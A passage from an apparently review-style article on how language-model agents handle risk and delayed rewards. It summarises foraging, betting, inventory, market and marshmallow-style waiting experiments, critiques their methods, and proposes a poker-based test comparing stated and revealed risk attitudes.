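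Some researchers separate these influences by fitting several parameters at once. In a foraging task with predators, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) estimated risk preference separately from how quickly agents learned and how far they generalised from one location to others. Llama 3.3 70B's risk preference averaged 0.65, compared with 0.74 for people, and its learning rate was 0.71, compared with 0.53 for people. The model also chose safer locations than people did. If only one parameter had been fitted, faster learning about the predators could have been mistaken for caution.

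*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) similarly separated risk aversion from distorted probabilities and inconsistent choices in a betting task. Claude usually bet over 60% and GPT under 50%, and the models adjusted their bets to the odds less than people did. The paper calls this betting stable, but a model that stakes about the same share at different odds has no single γ. For even-money bets, the formula above reduces to 2p − 1 when γ = 1, so someone with that γ should stake 20% of their money when the chance of winning is 60%, and 80% when it is 90%.

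### Assigned profiles in inventory and trading

Inventory experiments test whether a risk profile assigned in the prompt carries over into later decisions. *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm* ran multi-round experiments with risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents, and agents with no assigned profile. The risk-averse agents tended to maximise their inventory. The other three types did not differ significantly in how much they focused on their own profit.

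Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, found a similar effect in the beer game, a classic supply chain simulation. Four agents, from the retailer to the manufacturer, ordered stock for 24 periods. Customers wanted between 0 and 8 units per period. Each unit in storage cost 0.5 per period, and each unfilled order cost 1. Risk-averse agents built up large inventories and caused the largest swings in orders further up the chain, while risk-neutral agents caused the smallest.

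But the study defines a risk-averse agent as one that over-orders to avoid running out, so these agents may simply have been following an instruction about stock. High stock alone is also not a sign of risk aversion. Because running out costs twice as much as storage, a risk-neutral retailer planning for one period should stock enough to meet demand two thirds of the time, which is about 5.3 units when average demand is only 4.

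*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that agents' decisions in the beer game varied between runs even when customer demand and the state of the supply chain were the same. Researchers who compare risk profiles using one run each could mistake this variation for a difference in risk attitude.

Assigned profiles have had uneven effects in markets too:

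- **Prediction market.** *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) assigned risk tolerances to GPT-5.2 agents. Those with low tolerance traded so rarely in pilot runs that the researcher removed them.
- **Auction.** In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), risk-seeking instructions raised the reserve price, the lowest price a seller will accept. Risk-averse instructions produced about the same prices as no instruction.
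- **Choosing shares.** In *AlphaAgents* (2025), an agent with a risk-averse prompt recommended selling a company's shares, while the same agent with a risk-neutral prompt recommended buying. A risk-seeking prompt gave nearly the same results as the risk-neutral one.

Models with no assigned risk profile behaved like those assigned a risk-averse one in the auction, but like those assigned a risk-neutral or risk-seeking one in the first inventory study. The studies may have used different models, so this does not show that one model changed its attitude. Still, where a model with no assigned profile falls among these labels has to be measured separately for each task. All of these experiments test whether a model follows an assigned profile, not whether the attitude it reports without one predicts its decisions.

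### Waiting for a larger reward

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) has the clearest trade-off over time in an agent task. It adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. Agents had 20 steps, each standing for a minute. They could claim 1 point at any step, which ended the episode, or wait until the end for 2 points. Across eight models and 84,540 runs, agents claimed early in about one in six.

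Most of these agents had assigned personas, such as a child or someone who craves sweets. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran the same task on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*. The odds of claiming at any given minute were 66 times higher for a child persona than for an adult one. Almost every agent waited to the end when both age and cravings were removed from the prompt.

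This is weak evidence of how patient the model is. A hyperbolic chooser would refuse to wait 20 minutes for double the reward only if its k were above 72 per day, and the steepest item on the money questionnaire corresponds to 0.25. A model could therefore have any discount rate found in the money studies and still wait. The wait is also simulated, since the prompt just states that another minute has gone by.

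Late claims are hard to explain by discounting, because under both the exponential and the hyperbolic formula, waiting becomes more attractive as the end approaches. With five minutes left, an agent would claim only if its k were above 288 per day. Yet some agents waited for most of the episode and then claimed. In the last six steps, agents weighed costs against benefits in 42% of their stated reasons and cited fatigue or boredom in another 20%. Bogdanov and colleagues classify the text of these reasons but do not treat it as evidence of what caused the decisions. The late claims may come from random variation or from agents acting out their personas.

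Advice about saving covers more realistic delays. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compared a language model's recommendations over a lifetime with a standard economic model of saving. The economic model could reproduce the advice only by assuming unrealistically high patience. However, the advice followed simple saving and withdrawal rules, and it told people who lost their jobs to cut spending instead of drawing on their savings. Following a rule such as "save a fixed share of income" can look like extreme patience even if the language model never weighs the present against the future. The recommendations are also for someone else, so the language model itself never has to wait.

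### Testing stated attitudes against play

None of these poker, betting, trading, inventory or waiting studies appears to have compared a model's own stated risk or time preference with its decisions. The poker study shows stable behaviour, and the inventory and market studies show how models respond to assigned profiles. The direct comparisons of stated preferences and decisions in the same model come from the card and balloon tasks and from medical diagnosis, where each case is a separate decision. Survival simulations involve repeated decisions but do not include a matching statement of how much risk the model would accept.

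Combining results from different studies does not fill the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to risk-neutral in Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles but entered relatively few hands at poker. These results may be consistent, because even a risk-neutral player folds most hands at a six-seat table.

A better test would use poker decisions in which the model is the last to act and no cards or bets are still to come, which removes most of the strategy. In separate sessions, the researcher would ask the model to estimate its chance of winning, to make its decision, and to describe how much risk it generally accepts. In another session, the researcher would offer the same stakes as a plain gamble, such as a choice between keeping 900 chips and taking a 35% chance of 1,580 chips, with 620 otherwise. If the model accepts the plain gamble but folds a hand to which it assigned a 35% chance of winning, its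 attitude to risk does not explain the fold.
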